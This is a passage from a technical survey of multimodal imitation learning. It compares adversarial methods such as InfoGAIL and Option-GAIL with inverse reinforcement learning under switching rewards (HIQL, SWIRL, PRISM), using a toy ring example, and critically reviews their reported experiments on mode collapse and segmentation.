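Several later methods nevertheless use reverse KL. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) chooses it partly for its mode-seeking behaviour, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that AIRL minimises it too. H-AIRL inherits this objective from AIRL, so its penalty for omitting a mode is also finite. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence along with the policy instead of fixing it in advance.

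No choice of divergence can recover the order of the modes if the comparison covers only state-action pairs. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between state-action frequencies is never larger than the divergence between whole trajectories. On the ring, the gap between the two is almost as large as possible for the walker that tosses a coin at every step. Its long-run state-action divergence is 0, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole eight-step walks from cell 0 is 0.680.

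### Adding an autoencoder to GAIL

Wang and colleagues try to combine the coverage of likelihood-based training with GAIL's robustness. They first train a variational autoencoder on the demonstrations. Its encoder reads a whole demonstration in both directions and summarises it as a vector $z$. One decoder predicts each action from the state and $z$, and another predicts the next state.

In the adversarial stage, each rollout imitates a particular demonstration:

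1. Pick a demonstration and encode it as $z$.
2. Run the policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, holding $z$ fixed.
3. Update the discriminator $D(s,a|z)$, which compares the rollout with that demonstration.
4. Update the policy with the discriminator's output as its reward.

If the encoder gives the true posterior and the discriminator is ideal, the policy minimises

$$2\int p(z)\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(\rho_E(\cdot|z),\,\rho_\pi(\cdot|z)\big)\,dz - \log 4.$$

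When $z$ identifies the mode, each comparison involves only one mode. In the 80/20 example, an imitator that always produces the common mode matches 80% of the demonstrations perfectly and 20% not at all, so its average divergence is $0.2 \times 0.693 = 0.139$, compared with 0.075 without $z$. Conditioning on $z$ never more than doubles the penalty for omitting a mode, so much of the protection against losing modes probably comes from how the rollouts begin. One rollout in five uses the code of a rare demonstration, and the policy starts from the frozen autoencoder's actions and adds a learned correction. It therefore attempts the rare mode from the start and can receive the reward for it.

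The main test of diversity used a two-legged walker and 1,200 demonstrations from 60 policies with different speeds and styles. GAIL, with the same architecture and settings, mixed the behaviours incoherently and showed much less variety. Wang and colleagues support this comparison with a video and do not count how many styles each method reproduced. In their numerical comparison, the full method matched the demonstrated speeds more closely than the autoencoder alone. On a simulated humanoid, with training demonstrations from six controllers, the adversarial stage also greatly reduced falls.

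Vahabpour and colleagues suggest that their method separates modes better than InfoGAIL or an autoencoder combined with GAIL because it relies on behavioural cloning to separate them. The other two methods change the GAIL objective to encourage separation.

In Wang and colleagues' method, the vector $z$ stays fixed during a rollout, so it cannot provide the missing memory on the ring. Every recording there has the same alternating laps, so it gets the same $z$, and the discriminator still compares single state-action pairs. A policy that tosses a coin at every step is therefore still optimal.

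### Two equally likely codes for unequal modes

InfoGAIL assumes that the proportions of the modes are known in advance, which creates a different problem when they are wrong. Suppose 80% of the recordings show a common mode throughout and 20% a rare one, while the policy has two equally likely codes. It cannot both separate the modes completely and produce them in the right proportions:

| Policy with two equally likely codes | Share of the common mode | Cost, 2 × JSD | Mutual information |
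|---|---|---|---|
| One mode per code | 50% | 0.101 | 0.693 |
| Code 1 always common, code 2 common 60% of the time | 80% | 0 | 0.164 |

The first row is worse by $2 \times 0.0507$ in GAIL's objective but has 0.529 nats more mutual information. Of these two policies, the one with complete separation therefore scores better overall when the weight on mutual information exceeds $0.101/0.529 \approx 0.19$. At a lower weight, the policy with the right frequencies scores better, and its code 2 stands for a mixture of both modes.

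Policies between these two extremes do better at moderate weights. At a weight of 0.1, the best policy produces the common mode 76% of the time. This share falls to 69% as the weight rises to about 0.21, where the best policy switches to complete separation and the share drops to 50%.

Complete separation is also a local optimum at any positive weight. If code 2 produces a very small share of the common mode, the loss of mutual information outweighs the improvement in the frequencies. A training run that has separated the codes may therefore keep them separate even when the weight is low.

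Adding codes is one possible remedy. With five equally likely codes, four can produce the common mode and one the rare mode, which matches the frequencies. But the mutual-information reward then also encourages the policy to behave differently under each of the four codes that share a mode, even if the demonstrations show no such differences.

Another remedy is to learn the prior. Codes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 can each represent one mode without adding to the divergence, and their mutual information is 0.500. A reward that includes the codes' entropy still favours using them equally. At a weight of 0.1, the best share for the common mode is again about 76%, but each code now produces only one mode.

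### Imbalanced demonstrations: Ess-InfoGAIL

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, combine a learned prior with a small number of labels. Their method makes three changes to InfoGAIL:

- The code distribution is learned. Gumbel-softmax samples let the gradient reach its probabilities, so that the policy's overall behaviour can match the demonstrations.
- The posterior network trains on labelled demonstrations (between 0.5% and 2% of the data) as well as on rollouts.
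- On unlabelled demonstrations, an extra term rewards the posterior network for confident predictions whose average frequencies agree with the learned prior.

The tests used demonstrations from separately trained policies, each with one goal. Reacher, for example, is a robot arm with six possible targets, and the target is missing from the observed state. The table shows normalized mutual information between the codes and the true modes, averaged over ten seeds. Elastic-InfoGAIL is a version with a learned prior and a contrastive loss but no labels:

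| Method | 2D paths | Reacher | Pusher | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | 0.742 | 0.301 | 0.604 | 0.657 | 0.550 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | 0.773 | 0.311 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without Gumbel-softmax | 0.892 | 0.607 | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.638 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.910 | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.696 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the labels. The full method improves on InfoGAIL by 0.215 on average, and removing the Gumbel-softmax prior reduces that gain by only 0.039. Without labels, a learned prior helps slightly on three tasks and hurts on two.

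The distribution of labels may also matter. ACGAIL, which used labels for all the data, scored lower than Ess-InfoGAIL on every task. Fu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between modes harmed ACGAIL's classifier, whereas the small labelled set they used for Ess-InfoGAIL contained equal amounts of each mode.

On Reacher, when the most common mode went from 20 to 200 times as frequent as the rarest, Ess-InfoGAIL's score fell from 0.704 to 0.625 and InfoGAIL's from 0.328 to 0.291. InfoGAIL already scored poorly at the lowest imbalance tested, and the comparison does not include balanced data, so we cannot attribute all of its low scores to a wrong prior.

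Normalized mutual information is also an incomplete measure of coverage. Suppose a policy with six equally likely codes reaches only three of the six targets, with two codes for each. Dividing the mutual information by the smaller entropy gives a perfect score of 1, and dividing it by the average entropy still gives 0.76, although half the modes are missing. Counting the modes the policy produces would reveal the missing ones. Fu and colleagues do report that GAIL and InfoGAIL often kept only some of the modes. In Reacher, the arms trained with these methods reached only a few targets, and some methods had a lower average reward than a random policy.

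Methods whose codes switch during a rollout do not need a fixed prior of this kind. Directed-Info GAIL copies its code sequences from the labelled demonstrations during training, and Option-GAIL learns how often to choose each option. OptionGAN reintroduces the problem by penalizing unequal use of its options, which may be why relaxing the penalty helped on some tasks.

### When one option takes over

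Option-GAIL labels the demonstrations with its own policy, so two options that both toss a fair coin can reach zero divergence on the ring. A single option can too. If the imitator always chooses option 1 and tosses a fair coin at every step, the E-step labels every recorded step "option 1". The rollouts and the labelled demonstrations then have the same long-run frequencies, so this collapsed policy is a global optimum.

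The Viterbi algorithm does not prevent this, because only one labelling has a positive probability.

The entropy reward can even make collapse the better solution. As written, the objective rewards randomness at both policy levels. The single coin-tossing option receives 0.693 times the entropy weight at every step, while the correct solution receives no entropy reward because every choice is certain. In the experiments, only the high-level policy received an entropy reward, so the two solutions tie.

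This is the single policy for the whole task that Chen, Lan and Aggarwal warn about. They expect it to perform poorly, but on the ring its return matches the demonstrator's. The collapse shows up instead in the order of the laps and in options that no longer affect the actions. Counting the active options is not a reliable test, because Jing and colleagues point out that a hierarchical policy needs fewer options to imitate a demonstrator that has no options.

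Directed information does not solve the problem when laps strictly alternate. Under the correct options, only the first code contributes to it, adding at most $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats, or 0.0017 nats per step over 100 laps. The collapsed policy scores zero, so the two solutions differ by no more than this small amount.

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal's version of the term favours the correct options if the demonstrator tosses a coin before each lap. It is therefore most useful when the demonstrator's choices are unpredictable, which they may not be in a fixed routine such as reaching and then grasping.

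For both kinds of demonstrator, the recorded actions are more likely under a policy that tracks the direction than under one that chooses it at random at every step. Initialising both levels by hierarchical cloning could therefore help if the options start out different enough for expectation-maximization to separate them.

Labels also help. An imitator that uses only option C and tosses a coin at each step has a divergence of 0.433 if every demonstration has its true labels, C or N. The divergence falls to 0.047 if only 20% of the demonstrations have labels and the policy labels the rest. This is a weak signal, and in Seo and Unhelkar's landmark tests, labels for 20% of the demonstrations did little for Option-GAIL.

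### Switches that the demonstrations do not contain

Sometimes a mode is missing from the demonstrations altogether. If a driver makes a certain manoeuvre in 1% of drives, the probability that 50 independent recordings contain no example of it is 0.61. If the driver makes it in 5% of drives, the probability is still 0.08. The learner has no way to distinguish a forbidden manoeuvre from one that was merely not recorded.

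A missing switch can be less obvious than a missing mode. Suppose each recording of the ring demonstrator lasts exactly eight steps, with one clockwise lap followed by one anticlockwise lap. The recordings contain both modes and the switch from C to N, but they end before the switch from N back to C. The formula that recovers the high-level policy from the option-occupancy measure then has nothing to divide by:

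$$\pi_H(C\,|\,0,N) = \frac{0}{0}.$$

If the training rollouts also last eight steps, the choice never affects the objective. The policy imitates every recording perfectly, and what it does next depends on how its neural network generalises. If it chooses C and N with equal probability, it completes the next eight-step pattern only half the time.

Longer training rollouts would favour switching back to C, because this takes the walker to the familiar switch from C to N one lap later. But the adversarial reward would favour C even if the demonstrator had intended to continue anticlockwise forever, because the recordings would be the same. The preference for C is therefore not evidence of what the demonstrator intended.

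An untried switch also tests the low-level policies, because the new option may begin in states where it has no data. Wang and colleagues tested this with their humanoid by blending the vector $z$ of one demonstration into another's over 20 control steps. Although its training had included no such transitions, the humanoid often made them successfully, but not always. Wang and colleagues chose when to switch, as Sharma and colleagues did when they reversed the order of the circles, so neither result is evidence about a high-level policy.

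More recordings help only if they include the missing switch. Another remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in situations the learner reaches. Ke and colleagues propose a version of reverse-KL imitation that does this, although they note that such questions are impractical in some domains. If the demonstrator has memory, the question also has to include the relevant history. On the ring, "What would you do in cell 0?" has two correct answers, depending on the direction of the last lap.

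### Does pre-training prevent mode collapse?

Sharma and colleagues claim that codes learned by behavioural cloning prevent mode collapse in Directed-Info GAIL. There is good reason to expect some protection, because pre-training averages over the demonstrations, so a rare mode counts even if the policy never visits it. The adversarial stage then takes its code sequences from the demonstrations, so if the codes correspond to modes, a rare mode's code appears as often as the mode does.

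However, the policy may not perform the rare mode when it receives that code. Directed-Info GAIL's discriminator does not receive the code, unlike Wang and colleagues' discriminator, so the penalty for omitting a 20% mode is still 0.075 instead of 0.139. The reward for following the codes, $\lambda_1\log Q(c_t|c_{t-1},s_t)$, has to provide the rest of the protection.

This reward works if the state reveals which code should be active or when the code should change, as on the ring with alternating laps. Its strength depends on $\lambda_1$. On Walker, where $\lambda_1 = 0.001$, a state in which the encoder gives the scheduled code a probability of only 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.0046, compared with GAIL's reward of 0.693 for a perfectly matched step. If the demonstrator tosses a coin before each lap, the encoder cannot predict the direction, so the reward provides no protection.

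Pre-training can also fail to find useful codes. This may happen on the ring if the prior makes both codes equally likely at every step. An encoder trained only on the demonstrations cannot supply a switch that is missing from them.

The experiments do not show whether pre-training prevents mode collapse, because Sharma and colleagues report returns and plots but no measure of mode coverage. On Hopper and Walker, GAIL's returns were close to those of Directed-Info GAIL, so there is no sign of a collapse that pre-training could have prevented. The Circle-World plots show both directions, but there is no run without pre-trained codes for comparison. A direct test would use demonstrations with known modes of unequal frequency and count how many modes and switches the policy reproduces with and without pre-training.

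## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning under switching rewards

Adversarial training can lose a mode because the policy learns from its own rollouts. Inverse reinforcement learning under switching rewards needs no rollouts because it fits a probability model directly to the recorded demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator pursues one reward function at a time and sometimes switches to another, as when a thirsty mouse heads for water and then goes home. The method must infer the reward functions, the rule for switching between them, and which one was active at each step.

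The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's (2000) argument that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. If so, rewards might also help determine where one mode ends and the next begins.

### Several rewards and a Markov chain

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), in which a hidden intention $z_t$ selects one of $K$ reward functions. Intentions follow a Markov chain, with starting probabilities $\Pi_i$ and a probability $\Lambda_{ij}$ of moving from intention $i$ to intention $j$ at each step. These probabilities do not depend on the state.

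Under intention $i$, the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy, which gives better actions higher probability:

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q_i(s,a')}, \qquad Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a').$$

If one action's value $Q_i$ is 1 higher than another's, the demonstrator is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to choose it. Using the maximum assumes that the demonstrator chooses perfectly from the next step onwards, but in the model the demonstrator chooses noisily at every step.

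The probability of the recorded actions together with one sequence of intentions is

$$\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0|s_0)\prod_{t\ge1}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t|s_t),$$

apart from factors for the environment, which don't depend on the intentions. Summing over all sequences gives the likelihood. HIQL increases it by expectation-maximization:

1. Compute the Boltzmann policy for each current reward function.
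2. Use the Baum–Welch algorithm to find the probability of each intention at each step, given the whole recording.
3. Update $\Pi$ and $\Lambda$ to match the expected starting intentions and changes.
4. For each intention, draw a subset of the recorded steps, including each step with the probability that it belongs to that intention.
5. Find a reward function that explains each subset.

Baum–Welch makes one forward pass and one backward pass over the recording. The forward pass computes $\alpha_t(i)$, the joint probability of the recording up to step $t$ and intention $i$ being active at that step. The backward pass computes $\beta_t(i)$, the probability of the rest of the recording given that intention $i$ is active at step $t$. The product $\alpha_t(i)\beta_t(i)$, divided by its sum over intentions, is the probability needed in step 2.

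In the earlier example, a recording goes clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise, and each option takes its own direction with probability 0.9 and persists with probability 0.8. The middle action alone gives the anticlockwise option a probability of 0.90 at that step. Adding the first action lowers this to 0.76, and adding the last lowers it to 0.53. The Viterbi algorithm in Option-GAIL would label all three steps "clockwise", whereas HIQL divides the middle step almost equally between the two rewards.

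### Rewards calculated from counted actions

When the transition probabilities are known, HIQL solves step 5 by inverse action-value iteration. This method counts how often each action occurs in each state of the subset, which gives an empirical policy $\hat\pi_i$, and then looks for a reward function whose Boltzmann policy equals $\hat\pi_i$. If every action has positive probability, one solution is

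$$r_i(s,a) = \log\hat\pi_i(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}\log\hat\pi_i(a'|s').$$

With this reward, $Q_i = \log\hat\pi_i$, so the Boltzmann policy is exactly $\hat\pi_i$.

Any division of the recordings therefore has reward functions that reproduce its action frequencies, so the reward calculation cannot rule out any division. The likelihood is the same as for a model with one table of action probabilities per intention and no rewards. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) explicitly uses this order in a related method, first learning the weights of behavioural motifs and then calculating a time-varying reward from them.

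### What HIQL found in grids and mice

Zhu and colleagues first simulated a demonstrator crossing a 5×5 grid towards a goal. Each time it hit a barrier, it switched with probability 0.3 between heading for the goal and returning to the start. They compared HIQL with dynamic IRL, which models the reward as a mixture of maps whose weights vary smoothly over time. HIQL predicted held-out actions better, and its estimate of when the demonstrator had given up on the goal was close to the truth. But HIQL also predicted better when both methods had only one intention, so its advantage came partly from how it solves for rewards.

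Dynamic IRL did better than HIQL on one measure, expected value difference, which compares the values of the true and learned policies under the true reward (lower is better). For the goal-seeking policy, dynamic IRL scored 2.97 with its best setting and HIQL scored 5.58. However, dynamic IRL struggled with the policy of returning to the start.

The main real-world data came from mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. In mice deprived of water, HIQL found one intention that led to the water port, which Zhu and colleagues called "thirsty", and another that led back to the entrance, which they called "tired". Mice with free access to water had an "exploring" intention instead of a "thirsty" one.

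In a third test, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed from time to time. The state included the last three choices and their outcomes, so it already contained much of the memory. In the model with three intentions, the mice chose correctly in 86%, 64% and 56% of trials under the three respective intentions. A statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three partly because they were easier to interpret biologically.

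Each HIQL fit is the best of ten runs from random starting points, chosen by likelihood on the test data. Choosing this way biases HIQL's test scores somewhat upward.

### Switching that depends on the state

HIQL's chain cannot express a rule such as "reverse in cell 0", because its switching probabilities are the same in every state. The earlier *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) allows such rules by making the probability of the next reward function depend on the current state as well as the previous reward function. Its rewards depend only on features of the state.

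The switching rule can also use features, which lets it generalise to places where the demonstrator never went. In one simulation, Nguyen and colleagues removed every recording that visited a certain barrier, and the fitted switching probabilities there were still very close to the true ones. Features can therefore make up for switches missing from the recordings, which a separate probability for each state cannot do, but only if the chosen features govern switching.

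Nguyen and colleagues also fitted recordings of 59 taxi trips over a network of 193 road segments. One reward function favoured driving directly to the destination and the other a detour along certain roads. Drivers tended to keep the detour intention at low speed and abandon it at high speed. With three reward functions, two came out similar.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, combined state-dependent switching with rewards that can depend on earlier states. Their method, SWIRL, can model a mouse that values reaching the water port but not staying there. In a simulated grid with known modes, only the versions with state-dependent switching recovered the segments accurately and reliably. Of these, only the version that also used the previous state recovered the rewards accurately.

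On the labyrinth data, SWIRL found water, home and explore modes. Visits to the port usually came near the end of a water segment, although the method was not given the port's location. This outside check is stronger evidence for the segments than a plausible name for the mode, but it does not provide a true label for each step.

Ke, Wu and colleagues also note that SWIRL reduces to an autoregressive hidden Markov model without rewards when the environment is deterministic. The better segments in their simulation therefore may not come from the rewards, since versions that all had switching rewards differed sharply in accuracy depending on their switching rule.

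### A recurrent network for the intentions: PRISM

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces HIQL's Markov chain with a recurrent neural network. This method, PRISM, can account for causes that build up over many steps, such as fatigue. SWIRL would have to add those steps to the state, which would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the history.

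At step $t$, the network receives an observation $\varphi_t$, updates its memory and outputs a weight $f_\theta(\varphi_t)_k$ for each intention $k$. PRISM combines these weights with the Boltzmann policies to obtain

$$w_{t,k} = \frac{f_\theta(\varphi_t)_k\,\pi_k(a_t|s_t)}{\sum_j f_\theta(\varphi_t)_j\,\pi_j(a_t|s_t)}.$$

For example, if the network assigns weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two intentions, and their policies assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 to the recorded action, then $w$ is 0.34 for the first intention and 0.66 for the second.

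In this model, the intentions at different steps are independent given the observations and actions, because steps depend on each other only through the network's memory. Computing $w$ for $n$ steps takes time proportional to $nK$, whereas Baum–Welch takes time proportional to $nK^2$.

The maximisation step then separates exactly into one problem for the network and one for each intention:

$$\max_\theta\sum_{t,k}w_{t,k}\log f_\theta(\varphi_t)_k, \qquad \max_{r_k}\sum_t w_{t,k}\log\pi_k(a_t|s_t).$$

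Solving the left-hand problem trains the network to predict the weights $w$, and inverse action-value iteration solves the right-hand problem for each reward function. Optional terms penalize changes in the network's output between steps. Sheng and colleagues used these terms on the labyrinth data but set them to zero in the other experiments.

### PRISM's tests

The first test used a 5×5 grid with a hidden frustration counter $c$, which increased at every barrier. The demonstrator changed intention with probability $\min(0.15c, 0.9)$, and each change reset the counter to zero. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, and HIQL was a close second. PRISM also had a lower expected value difference than HIQL for both the goal-seeking policy (2.40 against 2.51) and the abandoning policy (5.60 against 6.12), but the gap for the goal-seeking policy is well within the variation between runs.

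According to the text, the difference is lowest under both intentions, but the paper's table contradicts this. Inverse action-value iteration with one intention scored 2.06 for the goal-seeking policy and a worse 6.74 for the abandoning policy.

On the labyrinth, PRISM and SWIRL each used three intentions and the same 238 trajectories of 500 steps. PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73. If these are averages per step, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48 for the action the mouse took. PRISM also found water, home and explore intentions.

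The largest test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm remotely. Sheng and colleagues grouped the camera images into 2,048 discrete states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases of approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The researchers named these phases from the images, and reported neither a score against true labels nor results from a rival method on this dataset.

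The held-out log-likelihood rose with every added intention:

| Number of intentions | Labyrinth | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

The likelihood therefore did not identify the number of modes. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four intentions on BridgeData because adding more produced very short segments that they could not name.

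The recurrent network can also fail to separate the intentions. When a transformer replaced it on the labyrinth, the model with three intentions scored −0.871, the same as the model with one. This looks like code collapse, and it shows that likelihood training reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't eliminate it.

The likelihoods may also be too high because, in the tabular experiments, the observation $\varphi_t$ contains both the state and the action at step $t$. The network therefore receives the action that the policies have to predict. For example, a walker on the ring might choose each direction by tossing a fair coin. A network that receives the current direction could select a clockwise intention for each clockwise step and an anticlockwise one for the rest. If the test score weights the policies by the network's output, the log-likelihood would be 0 per step, although the best expected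 value for predicting a fair coin is −0.693.

The paper gives no formula for its test likelihood, so it is unclear how much this affected the comparison with SWIRL. The labyrinth has four actions, so four intentions could have reached a score near 0 in this way. PRISM scored −0.587, so the effect was at most partial. A test in which the network receives only earlier actions would show how large it was.

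### Do rewards settle the segments?

On the ring, two pairs of options reproduce the demonstrator exactly: C and N, which always move clockwise and anticlockwise respectively, and A and B, which change direction from cell to cell. Whether the method can use rewards to choose between these pairs depends on which rewards it allows.

If rewards can depend on the action, they cannot. When each option takes its preferred step with probability 0.99 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula for $r_i$ gives about −0.001 for a preferred step and −4.60 for the opposite step in every cell, for any pair of options. More generally, any deterministic option is optimal under a reward that is 1 for its own steps and 0 for all others.

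Rewards that depend only on the cell rule out both pairs. In cell 1, a clockwise step leads to cell 2 and an anticlockwise step leads to cell 0. In cell 3, a clockwise step leads to cell 0 and an anticlockwise step leads to cell 2. "Always clockwise" therefore cannot be strictly best, because cell 1 would require $V(2) > V(0)$ and cell 3 would require $V(0) > V(2)$. The same argument rules out option A, which needs clockwise steps in both cell 0 and cell 2.

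A Boltzmann policy does not escape the problem. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a clockwise step from cell $i$. The log-odds of a clockwise step are $\gamma(V(2)-V(0))$ in cell 1 and $\gamma(V(0)-V(2))$ in cell 3, so $p_1+p_3=1$. Similarly, $p_0+p_2=1$. The probability of completing a clockwise lap is therefore

$$p_0(1-p_0)\,p_1(1-p_1) \le \tfrac{1}{16},$$

which is no better than a fair coin.

With switching that depends on the cell and the previous reward, at least four state-only rewards are needed to reproduce the alternating laps. One suitable set rewards being in either of two neighbouring cells. Under the reward for cells 1 and 2, for instance, the walker heads for those cells and then moves back and forth between them. If these rewards are large enough, changing between them every two steps reproduces the demonstrator as closely as we like:

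| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0→1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→0 | 0→3 | 3→2 | 2→1 | 1→0 |
| Rewarded cells, first version | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Rewarded cells, second version | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

Both versions use the same four rewards, but the first changes reward in cells 0 and 2, while the second does so only in cells 1 and 3 and therefore misses every real reversal. Even if all the reward functions were known, they would not determine the segments.

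The switching rule has at least as much influence. HIQL's chain does not use the cell, so with options C and N it does best by switching with probability 1/4 at every step. The log-likelihood per step is then

$$\tfrac14\log\tfrac14+\tfrac34\log\tfrac34 = -0.562.$$

Options A and B switch in six of eight steps, so their best switching probability is 3/4 and their score is identical. Zhu and colleagues start their chain with about a 0.95 probability of keeping the same intention. This would probably lead HIQL to C and N, but only because of where the search starts.

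A recurrent network, at the other extreme, can track the demonstrator's place in the eight-step pattern, so it can use any two options that go in opposite directions in every cell. All eight such pairs fit. A penalty on switching eliminates A and B but leaves C and N tied with a pair that differs from them only in cell 0 and places each boundary one step late.

| Rewards depend on | Switching depends on | Options that fit the ring |
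|---|---|---|
| State and action | Previous option and current cell | C and N, or A and B |
| State and action | Previous option only, as in HIQL | No pair exactly; C/N and A/B tie at −0.562 |
| State and action | Whole history | All eight pairs of opposite options |
| State only | Previous option and current cell | No pair; at least four rewards |

Restricting the rewards or the switching therefore helps in choosing segments. State-only rewards suit a mouse heading for water, because a single reward at the water port explains paths from anywhere in the maze, but they do not suit a demonstrator who aims to go round in circles unless the state includes direction. In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) instead restrict the switching to changes in local motion that recur consistently across demonstrations, and learn a reward for each sub-task between these changes.

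The demonstrator may also have only one reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a reward machine, which combines a reward function with a small memory of what has happened. On the ring, a machine that remembers the direction of the last step could reward every correct step, including the reversals in cell 0. The recordings cannot show whether the demonstrator changes its goal after each lap or has one goal of alternating directions.

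### Rewards in a changed environment

Sheng and colleagues describe reward functions as transferable to new dynamics, which would be an advantage over learning policies. They do not test this, however, and a policy alone does not determine its reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards for a demonstrator that maximises reward plus entropy. For a policy that doesn't change over time, they have the form

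$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')],$$

where $\nu$ can be any function of the state. Setting $\nu=0$ gives the logarithm of the policy, which is also what H-AIRL learns for its enlarged states and actions.

Different choices of $\nu$ can produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and one reward for option C gives 0 for a clockwise action and −4.6 for an anticlockwise one. Setting $\nu=10$ in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere gives a second reward, which adds 10 to both actions in cell 3 and subtracts 9 from each action that leads there. Both rewards make clockwise steps optimal on the original ring.

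Swapping the effects of the two actions in cell 2 trapped a walker trained on H-AIRL's reward between cells 1 and 2. The same swap traps the walker there under the original reward. A planner using the altered reward chooses the anticlockwise action in cell 2, reaches cell 3 and walks full laps, although the original recordings support both rewards equally well.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that rewards learned from demonstrations in several environments transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the data do not fully identify the reward.

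### How the two approaches compare

The approaches differ most in their training data and in how researchers evaluate them:

| | Adversarial imitation with codes or options | IRL with switching rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What the latent variable selects | A policy; in H-AIRL and OptionGAN also a reward | A reward, and through it a policy |
| What training learns | Policies and a discriminator, often with a posterior network | Rewards, their policies and a switching rule |
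| Likelihood | Not the adversarial objective, though explicit policies allow its calculation | Trains the model and usually scores it |
| Environment interaction | Rollouts throughout adversarial training | None, but most methods need known or estimated transition probabilities |
| Scale of problems | Continuous robot control, including humanoids, and driving from images | Grids, a 127-location maze, 193 road segments, and robot data reduced to 2,048 states |
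| Evidence for the modes | Mostly plots; label scores in a few simulations | Known modes in simulations; water-port visits and named phases in real data |
| Changed dynamics | No test of a frozen reward | Sheng and colleagues claim transfer but do not test it |

Training on likelihood has an advantage on the ring. A single coin-tossing option is a global optimum for Option-GAIL, but its log-likelihood is −0.693 per step. HIQL with options C and N achieves −0.562, and the same options with state-dependent switching achieve 0. Hierarchical behavioural cloning has the same advantage, so the advantage does not come from rewards.

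Without rollouts, the learner gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which is also a drawback of behavioural cloning. Planning with a learned reward could help, but tables of counted actions contain no information about states missing from the recordings.

None of these papers tests both approaches on the same demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues compare HIQL with dynamic IRL, a random policy and a standard model of animal learning. PRISM's baselines are all IRL methods, and Sheng and colleagues mention GAIL only as related work. SWIRL's baselines are other IRL methods and hidden Markov models. Nguyen and colleagues compare their method with a version that allows only one reward per recording.

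*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) lists InfoGAIL and the method of Hausman and colleagues alongside that of Nguyen and colleagues. It compares the methods' features, such as whether each needs a model of the environment, but not their results. The paper's own method infers the number of intentions, which the other methods usually require in advance, but assigns only one intention to each demonstration.

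Seo and Unhelkar's comparison of IDIL with Option-GAIL is the closest to a direct test, since IDIL in effect learns a reward for each intent. But IDIL trains with rollouts, so we can't infer from its more accurate labels that HIQL or PRISM would also beat Option-GAIL.

A direct comparison looks feasible. OneMover, one of Seo and Unhelkar's tasks, has known intentions and roughly 1,000 discrete states, fewer than the 2,048 that PRISM has already handled. Option-GAIL's two policy levels give explicit probabilities, so a forward pass could compute its held-out likelihood too. Researchers could then compare both approaches on held-out likelihood, return and the share of steps where they infer the correct intention.
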